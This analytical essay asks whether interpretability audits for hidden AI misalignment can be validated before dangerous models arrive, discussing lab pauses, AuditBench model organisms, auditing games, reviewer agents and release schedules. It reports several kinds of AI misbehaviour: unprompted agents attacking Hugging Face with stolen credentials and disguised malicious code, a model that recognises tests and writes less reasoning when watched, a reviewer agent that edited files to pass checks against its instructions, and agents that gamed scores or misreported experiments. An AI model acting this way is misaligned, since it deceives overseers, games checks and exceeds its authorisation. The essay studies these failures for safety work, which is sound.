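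That target still looks distant. Anthropic's auditing agents found a planted motivation in at most 15% of attempts, and its pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that people understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic may have until the end of 2027, depending on how one reads "by 2027".

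In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks directly for more time. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time used for interpretability, alignment, testing, and what he calls operational excellence.

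Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Validation has the same problem, since a method's miss rate on a model that could not deceive anyone is a poor guide to its miss rate on one that can. A year of delay may therefore be more useful later than earlier.

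However, gaining an extra year would require a large slowdown. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He does not say that this is the critical level, but if it is, adding a year would turn 6 months into 18 and 12 months into 24, so AI would have to advance at between a third and a half of its expected speed. Adding two years would require slowing it to between a fifth and a third of that speed.

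Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asks what developers should do with whatever time they get. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will. He calls the available time "lead time", which here counts as time added to the window.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
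| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No set period, and limited computing power |

Amodei's extra year or two would fall under Plan B. Plan C might be enough in the earlier example, where the validated method was ready three months after the dangerous model. But a company following Plan C has much else to do in those three months, since Greenblatt expects it to aim for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff of the work to AI systems.

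### What the pauses of 2026 bought

Developers have already paused some training, though for weeks rather than months. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

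In late September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

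Two weeks is about a seventh of the three-month shortfall in the example. OpenAI's two August delays overlapped, so their lengths can't simply be added. Shelving a release does not lengthen the window if staff keep using the model inside the company, unless reviews also delay each stage of that use.

The value of a pause also depends on what it stops. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while researchers went on studying the current ones. That kind of pause is ideal for validation because it delays the dangerous model while interpretability agents keep running, whereas a slow step shared by model development and interpretability delays both. OpenAI's September pause would also have stopped interpretability agents built on its most capable models, because those agents use tools to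 run experiments. Agents built on older models would have had to do the work.

OpenAI used the August delay to tighten its security and run more safety tests on Astra, the model whose skill at hacking had prompted the delay. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The delay produced more evidence, but OpenAI did not make the release depend on it. Neither company gave validating interpretability methods as a purpose of its pauses.

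### Rivals

80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back alone, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. The companies' own rules allow for this competitive pressure. OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic's current policy drops its earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints that includes this change.

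Amodei argues that companies should slow down together. He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, which he says would require a waiver from competition law so that the agreement isn't treated as collusion. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that companies can slow down whenever they like without anybody's approval. Sacks is right that the law does not stop one company from waiting, but a company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors.

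Legislation would spread the burden among developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added speed limits on AI self-improvement to his outline for a law. In April 2025, he had thought it made no sense to require interpretability scans because nobody could say what such a law should require. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

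A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and a treaty might be impossible to verify. Amodei compares an international speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had conceded a similar point in an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

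Political conditions have not helped developers buy time so far. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing to China.

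Lifland wants to know how to make a superintelligent system safe, which is more than a validated audit would tell him. V covers only the time needed to learn how often a method is right. Amodei's year or two could therefore be too short for Lifland's purpose but long enough to validate a particular method.

### Whether the time goes to validation

Buying time helps only if validation moves forward during it. Let B be the months bought and s the share of them in which validation actually progresses:

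V < W + sB

In the earlier example, the window is six months and validation takes nine, so the product sB must exceed three months. A company that bought a year but advanced validation during only a quarter of it would fall just short, because sB would equal exactly three months.

A low value of s is quite plausible. The four uses that Amodei names compete for the same staff and chips, and operational excellence will probably come first. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) explains that operational excellence covers monitoring, isolating agents from outside systems, and repairing faulty training environments. Agents broke out of their tests over the summer, so this is the work a company has the most reason to do immediately. No similar incident will make validation urgent until an audit misses something.

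Outsiders could at least report how companies spend the time. Amodei's first step was to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, but the access seems to have fallen short of what was promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that full access is expensive and annoying to provide because companies have intellectual property to protect.

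### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, would rather ask less of interpretability. He once believed that it was a realistic route, perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive AI's internal computations should be much harder to fake than its answers. By 2025 he had changed his mind, because the tools miss things and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception is part of the cleaner structure but isn't sure.

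His most serious doubt is about how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception, which could be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. He expects interpretability to be better at showing that a model is misaligned than at showing that it is aligned.

The argument is about systems far more capable than people, and Nanda does not think tests of outward behaviour will be highly reliable for these systems either. He makes an exception for research done by AI systems. He thinks they might do thousands of years of research before superintelligence arrives, and he can't predict what it would produce. So he is mainly pessimistic about human research, and he leaves open what interpretability agents could achieve.

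In the meantime, he wants several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. A probe takes little enough compute to run on everything a deployed model does, and it can trigger a more compute-intensive check when it fires. Even a weak safeguard helps if it catches problems the others miss. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal, behavioural tests catch 80% of such goals, and there are no false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. If an interpretability method that catches 15% of goals, independently of the tests, also finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.9%. With a method that catches half, it falls to 1.1%. If the method catches only goals that the tests would have caught anyway, the chance stays at 2.2%.

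### How much lead time a supporting role needs

A supporting method can have a much lower detection rate, which researchers can establish with far fewer tests. Suppose a method finds the flaw in every one of n independent test models. Researchers can then claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least a share d of such flaws if dⁿ is at most 0.05. A claim of 50% requires five models, 90% requires 29, 99% requires 299, and 99.9%, the level that Nanda tentatively suggests for high reliability, requires 2,995.

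The calendar saving is smaller than those numbers imply, because a team can train and test many model organisms at once. More of the saving comes from avoiding repeated rounds of improvement and testing. Researchers need another round if a method meant to be almost perfect misses a flaw, but they can use a supporting method that catches 40% of flaws as it is, as long as they account for the flaws it misses. Testing to either standard doesn't show whether planted flaws resemble the ones that arise on their own.

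How much validation remains depends on what the findings are allowed to do:

- If a finding is only a hint, the method needs hardly any, because other evidence has to confirm it. The reading that led researchers to the faulty training examples behind Claude's Russian replies was useful before anyone knew how often such readings are wrong.
- If a finding can stop a release but a clean report counts for nothing, researchers need the false-alarm rate, so that a developer does not hold back good models for no reason. They can do without the miss rate.
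- If a clean report counts in favour of release, as one piece of evidence in a safety case, they need the miss rate and also the overlap with other tests. To measure the overlap, they have to run all the tests on the same model organisms.

The second arrangement resembles a plan on Anthropic's alignment research blog. Under that plan, developers would audit a model at several points during training, using interpretability alongside other methods. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. This could work even if the audit had a fairly high miss rate, but rewinding takes calendar time. Repeating this process until the audit finds nothing could also select for flaws that the audit can't detect, and researchers would then need to measure the miss rate after all.

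A developer can also ask less of interpretability if the other layers work well. In 2025, Nanda thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was probably an easier gain than interpretability. But Astra wrote less when it was told someone was reading, which weakens that layer, and it can recognise tests, which weakens behavioural evaluation. Interpretability might offset some of this weakness. Nanda suggests finding and changing the activations that represent being in a test, so that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Researchers would have to validate this method too, by showing that the change stops the model from recognising the test without otherwise altering the behaviour they want to observe.

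## Which validation steps resist parallel research agents

To learn how often an interpretability method misses hidden flaws, researchers have to test it on models with known flaws, then check whether the result holds for models whose flaws are unknown. This takes six steps, and many agents working in parallel would save much more time on some than on others.

| Step | What sets the shortest possible time | What more agents can do |
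|---|---|---|
| Build model organisms | One or two short training runs | Build hundreds at once, but not make the flaws realistic |
| Score the method on them | One audit, once a sound score exists | Run every audit at the same time |
| Test predictions on unseen models | Getting models that nobody used to tune the method | Repeat blind tests that people can take only once |
| Repeat with an opponent who hides flaws better | The number of rounds | Shorten each round |
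| Have people review the results | Human attention | Screen out bad work first |
| Follow deployed models for missed problems | Waiting for the problems to appear | Read the records faster |

Some steps can overlap. Reviewers can start on the first results while later ones come in, and a developer can track its deployed models while researchers are still building test cases. But nobody can score a method on a model that does not exist yet, or train an opponent to beat a method that is still changing.

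### Building model organisms

Until recently, researchers had only a handful of models with planted flaws to practise on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all made from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The planted flaws cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

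The team planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. The resulting models often confessed when asked, which a model concealing its behaviour presumably would not do. The team therefore used two methods to train them not to confess. The method that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. The team produced 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against confession.

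Developers can make these models almost entirely in parallel. Each one is the same base model with two small sets of extra weights, one for the behaviour and one for hiding it. A developer has to train the behaviour into a model before training the model to hide it, but can train each model independently of the others. With enough chips, a developer could make 5,600 such models in about the time it takes to make one. Language models already write most of the training data.

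Making the flaws realistic is much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose flaw emerged more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking models with trained-in flaws by measuring how natural their activations look.

Researchers plant flaws in models because they often lack ground truth for misalignment that arises on its own and cannot easily control for other causes, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. Letting flaws arise during full training runs would take months, and researchers would then need a separate way to identify the flaws, which is the problem interpretability was supposed to solve.

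### Scoring the method

Once the test models exist, scoring can be very fast. Sheshadri and colleagues used an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent could chat with the suspect model and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups the team compared, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations, none of which had to wait for another.

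With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, and did not look at the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

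These rates are generous, because one correct guess in ten counted as a success.

Good tools also did not guarantee good audits. For a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a noisy tool distracted them from questions that would have worked. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Until it does, researchers have to validate the agent together with its tools, and may have to repeat this whenever either changes.

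Planted behaviours give the judge something definite to look for. Explanations of what a component does often have no such reference, so researchers score them against published explanations instead. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised one famous circuit but never mentioned recognising it during the analysis. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

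To test whether the agent was relying on memory, the team mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 70% of the data was scrambled. So the agent was using the evidence to some extent, but at lower noise levels it may have either remembered the answer or worked it out from the data that was still intact.

Comparing final answers also ignores how an agent reached them, so an agent that tested its hypothesis on new prompts scores the same as one that guessed well. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer, in which a program swaps the weights of two components that the agent grouped as doing the same job. If the grouping is right, the model's output should hardly change. Scores on this test rose with agreement with the experts in four of the five tasks the team tried, and showed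 no relation to it in the fifth. The test takes few resources and any number of agents could run it, but it checks only whether the agent grouped the right components together, not whether it described them correctly.

Designing the score used to judge agents' work is a serial step, because it has to be right before the parallel work starts. A poor score can do more harm when agents work fast. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to write short explanations of sparse-autoencoder features, and scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict where the feature would be active. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, an existing automatic tool 83.8%, and human interpretability experts 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the experts' explanations better because they covered exceptions and weak activations, but these details seem to have made the scoring model's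 predictions worse. Over successive versions, the agent drifted towards the style that scored well. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times to gain two percentage points without investigating anything further. A thousand such agents would have produced badly judged explanations much faster.

### How many cases are enough

A perfect record on n independent test models still leaves open, at 95% confidence, any miss rate up to the value of p that satisfies

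(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses. With one miss it takes 473 cases, and with two it takes 628. Parallel agents are well suited to this step, because 300 audits running at once take only as long as the slowest one.

The word "independent" carries most of the weight, however. Imagine a future method that finds the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models. What this would prove depends on what counts as a separate case:

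| What counts as one case | Cases | Highest miss rate left open |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 56 | 5% |
| Each planted behaviour | 14 | 19% |
| Each training recipe | 4 | 53% |

The bottom row is too pessimistic if behaviours matter as well as recipes, but the top row is probably too optimistic. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four recipes and 22.2% on the hardest, so two models made with the same recipe are not fully separate evidence. Agents can make more models from a known recipe overnight, but someone still has to devise recipes that differ in important ways, and nobody knows which differences are important.

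Even a perfect count says nothing about flaws unlike any that researchers planted. Suppose 300 clean results have limited the miss rate on familiar kinds of flaw to 1%, but a fifth of real flaws are of an unfamiliar kind, and the method misses half of those. Its overall miss rate could then be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

Ten times as many test cases would lower the 1% to 0.1%, but the total only to about 10.1%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the two numbers in the second term, which are guesses here and would also be guesses in a real safety case. Planting more flaws of the familiar kinds cannot improve those guesses. Researchers have to find real flaws, or learn enough about how flaws arise to plant more realistic ones, and it is hard to say how long either would take.

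### Testing on unseen models

A method can do well on the models its developers practised on and fail on others. One safeguard is an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams look for it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one such game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). The hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting faults in how training rewards a model, and further training had taught the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective.

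The auditing game was a fair test because the auditors did not know the model's flaw, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often auditors succeed. If the teams are treated as independent, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and only for one model with one flaw. The teams couldn't narrow that range by playing again, because by then they knew the flaw. Each new game with human players needs a new model or new auditors, and skilled auditors are scarce.

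Agents help most with repeating blind games. An agent can start each game with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the same game as often as they like. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the model from the Marks game. Sixteen blind attempts at one model are now routine, but without agents they would have required sixteen separate human teams.

But agents can stop being blind to the answers too. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data for others to use, and a future model's training data may include descriptions of them, much as Claude Opus 4.1's evidently included descriptions of the famous circuit. A public test set therefore becomes less reliable over time, and researchers will need new, secret models made by people who do not build the auditing tools.

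Developers can also make a test set less informative by tuning on it. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of their models before running the full comparison. One of those 12, a model biased against AI regulation, provides one of their best examples of interpretability helping. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. This result shows what the tool can do after tuning, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool would perform on a new model.

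The most important unseen models are the next generation, and adding more agents cannot make them arrive sooner without also bringing the danger closer. Meanwhile, researchers can use a method to predict how existing models will behave in new situations, then check the predictions. MechEvalAgent, an AI system for reviewing interpretability research, does something similar by testing whether a finding holds for a new model or new data. Human reviewers did not always accept its results. When it checked only that the early layers of another model did a similar job, they thought this was too shallow to show that the finding generalised.

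### Facing an opponent who hides flaws better

A dangerous model might hide its flaws better than any test model has so far. Researchers can prepare for this in repeated rounds, with one team training models to defeat the current auditing method and another team then improving the method. Each round has to wait for the one before, because the first team can't train models to evade a method that doesn't exist yet.

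Auditing tools can be much less effective on models that are better at resisting audits. On the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. This may be partly because the 12 models used to refine the tools all had the weaker training. A team that tested only on those 12 models would have concluded that several tools worked well.

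These models were also a fairly mild test. They were trained not to confess under questioning, but they weren't trained to disguise their activations from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Researchers would need to run more rounds against models trained to do that before they could claim much about a model with a strong motive to hide.

Agents can make each round shorter. If this step needs six rounds of three weeks each, it takes 18 weeks. Agents that trained the opponents and adjusted the tools in four days per round would cut it to 24 days. They could also try many opponents in each round and keep the best, which might reduce the number of rounds. Still, nobody can know beforehand that six rounds will be enough. The opponents may stop winning because the method has become good or because they can't find its remaining weaknesses, and copies of one AI model playing both sides could easily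 miss the same ones. A much more capable model might still find them, so this step has no natural end and somebody has to decide when to stop.

### Having people review the results

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago said, "In 2025, I think the bottleneck is no longer having agents running experiments." Tan (2025) said the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting them, and gave examples of why trusting them was hard. An agent might report that it had removed part of a model to see what changed, although its code contained no such experiment. Another wrote a validation check that ran no real test and only looked up whether a component was on the agent's own list.

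Tan's answer was to automate the reviewing too, with MechEvalAgent. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten in which agents repeated published work, ten in which agents explored open questions, and ten code repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent read each piece, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results and worked through a checklist. Three experts from the team used the same checklist, with one expert reviewing each piece.

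More than 90% of the pieces of research had at least one reproducibility failure, including many written by people. In one, an agent claimed strong support for a circuit even though its own test had given a performance of −4.2%. In another, the agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It missed 20 of the 87 problems they found but caught another 51 that they had missed. This agreement depended on running the code, and fell to about 45% for versions of the reviewer that could only read. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to review work by agents, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per piece across all 30 pieces. At the experts' speed, reviewing 300 audit reports would take 660 hours, or about eight working days for a team of ten.

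The experts and MechEvalAgent probably both missed some problems. The number can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The experts found 87 problems and MechEvalAgent found 118, with 67 in common, which suggests a total of 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153. Together they found 138, so both would have missed about 15. This estimate assumes that every reported problem was real and that the two searched independently. Subtle problems are probably hard for both to find, which would make the true number higher, while any false alarms among the 51 problems that only MechEvalAgent reported would make it lower.

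The reviewer also needed supervision. In early trials, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and access controls largely stopped this. Tan admitted in his talk that nobody knew how to evaluate the evaluator. The 2026 comparison with experts partly addresses this problem, but it relies on the scarce human attention that MechEvalAgent was meant to save.

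METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the attack on Hugging Face that July, shows what happens when people must rely on AI reviewers. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report four weeks after the first visit. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all this, so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

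The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Spot checks were difficult because individual messages made little sense without a lot of context, so the investigators had to defer to the agents more than they wanted. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

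The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so some of their errors leaned in that agent's favour. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst, running on the same model, to review the case, it erred further in the same direction by suggesting that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

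The analysts' honesty was also in doubt, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but say that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. METR read transcripts rather than activations, but an interpretability team with a thousand agents would face much the same choice between a slow review and one it could not fully trust.

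Sampling can reduce the work. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random share of an agent's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automatic checks have already flagged. If an agent had explained a million features, experts would have to check 50,000 explanations, which would take more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the only question is how often the agent is wrong, the 3/n rule allows a much smaller sample. Finding no errors in 300 random explanations, which would take about 50 hours to check, would put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, however many features the agent had explained.

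Checking a random sample of 300 explanations would be enough to decide whether an agent is generally reliable. It would give almost no protection against a wrong explanation of the one feature involved in deception, because the sample has only a 0.03% chance of including any particular one of a million features. People therefore also have to examine the most important findings closely, and they have to rely partly on the agents to identify them.

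### Following deployed models

The last check on a method is whether models that passed its audits later turn out to have serious flaws. Anthropic learned from real incidents, not from its own tests, that its pre-release auditing could miss severe misalignment. Such incidents are the best evidence about realistic flaws because nobody planted the flaws, but they are also the slowest evidence to collect.

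Suppose a flaw appears on average once every 12 months of a model's use. The chance that it has appeared after t months is 1 − e^(−t/12), which is 22% after three months, 63% after a year and 95% after three years. Heavy use shortens the wait for flaws that any user might trigger, since a million users get through a year's worth of conversations quickly. It helps less with a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, such as when the model has a real opportunity to copy itself or works on a task that lasts for weeks. Agents can simulate such circumstances, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave well in it. Agents clearly help by reading the records, so that a flaw does not go unnoticed after it has appeared.

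Measuring a miss rate this way takes longer still, because each real flaw counts as only one case. To show that a method misses no more than 10% of real flaws, researchers would need 29 flaws confirmed by other evidence, and the audit would have to catch all of them. A developer that released six models a year and found one real flaw in each would need almost five years. Several developers could finish sooner by pooling their cases, if they were willing to share their worst failures with one another.

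Both the method and the models would change in the meantime. Barez and colleagues want regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever developers improve the automated pipeline or train the model further, which developers now do many times in five years. Cases gathered with the old version would still be informative, but they would no longer measure the miss rate of the method the developer was using.

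## How long audits take compared with the gap between model releases

Ideally, an audit of one model finishes before the developer releases the next. At OpenAI, the median time between frontier model releases over the past year was eight weeks. The longest outside audit that OpenAI has agreed to will take four months.

### How often developers release models

The later dates in this table come from OpenAI's list of releases, Anthropic's *Announcements* and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that also covers Google. Fable is Anthropic's model line above Opus.

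| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
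| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (announced) | |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 41 |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 2 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 6 |

Google's four models belong to one line-up, so the days between them do not measure how soon one replaces another.

A company that waits for an audit also has to watch its rivals' releases. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, it would change hands twice during a four-month audit.

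There is no clear sign that releases slowed after Amodei's call in September. OpenAI's latest gap of 75 days is longer than most of its earlier gaps, probably in part because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released cheaper models on 22 September, 29 September and 26 October, so it never went more than 27 days without a launch in that time. Anthropic took 69 days to replace Fable 5.1, two weeks less than it took to replace Fable 5. Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 was the company's first launch at this level since its chief executive urged the industry to slow down. One gap per company can't establish a trend, and Amodei asked for slower growth in capabilities, which release dates measure only roughly.

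### How long outside audits take

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. Some work by outside organisations at the company is now getting longer again. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would study its models and safeguards from inside the company.

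The longest stated period is four months, given in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for that time, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look for this in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's own use of its models, and check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

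*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A fuller assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027.

OpenAI describes the scope of the other two assessments but not their length. In one, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. In the other, METR would assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but this still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

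Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training runs. Of the four firms' work, this is the closest to the audits that interpretability agents might do. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well make models safer, but it would be weak evidence for a board that wanted an independent opinion.

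The table below compares the stated lengths with OpenAI's six release gaps. The first row is a test of GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, a group that evaluates biological risks.

| Audit | Length | OpenAI gaps at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | 6 of 6 |
| Transluce, pilot | 6 weeks | 5 of 6 |
| Transluce, follow-up | about 8 weeks | 4 of 6, two with no day to spare |
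| Apollo Research | 4 months | none |

The lengths in the bottom rows are less of a problem than they look, because Apollo Research and Transluce are not auditing a single model, so a new release does not make their work worthless. The parties also agreed on these lengths in advance, and nobody yet knows whether four months is too short to answer Apollo Research's questions or longer than necessary.

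The table leaves out the time it takes to arrange an audit. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI announced the agreements 65 days later, and Transluce's staff will start about 80 days after the promise, a longer wait than any gap between OpenAI releases in the first table. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the meantime. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. A second round of audits should be quicker to arrange if the first sets the terms.

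Limits on access can also slow an audit. Transluce may ask for more access during its audit, but OpenAI decides each request. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what staff are discussing. An auditor who can't read those discussions may take weeks to find a problem that many employees already know about.

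Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the pilot's public results will cover only models already on the market. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could in principle act on it sooner.

### The weeks between a finished model and its launch

An audit used to decide whether a model may be released has to fit between the time auditors receive a near-final version and the launch. Requiring only that the audit take less time than the gap between releases (A < R) is more lenient. An audit that finishes a day before the next model arrives meets that condition, but people have already been using the audited model for weeks.

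SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for one such period:

- 26 October: SecureBio receives access.
- 30 October: it delivers preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it receives updated versions that OpenAI might launch.
- 13 November: it delivers its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.

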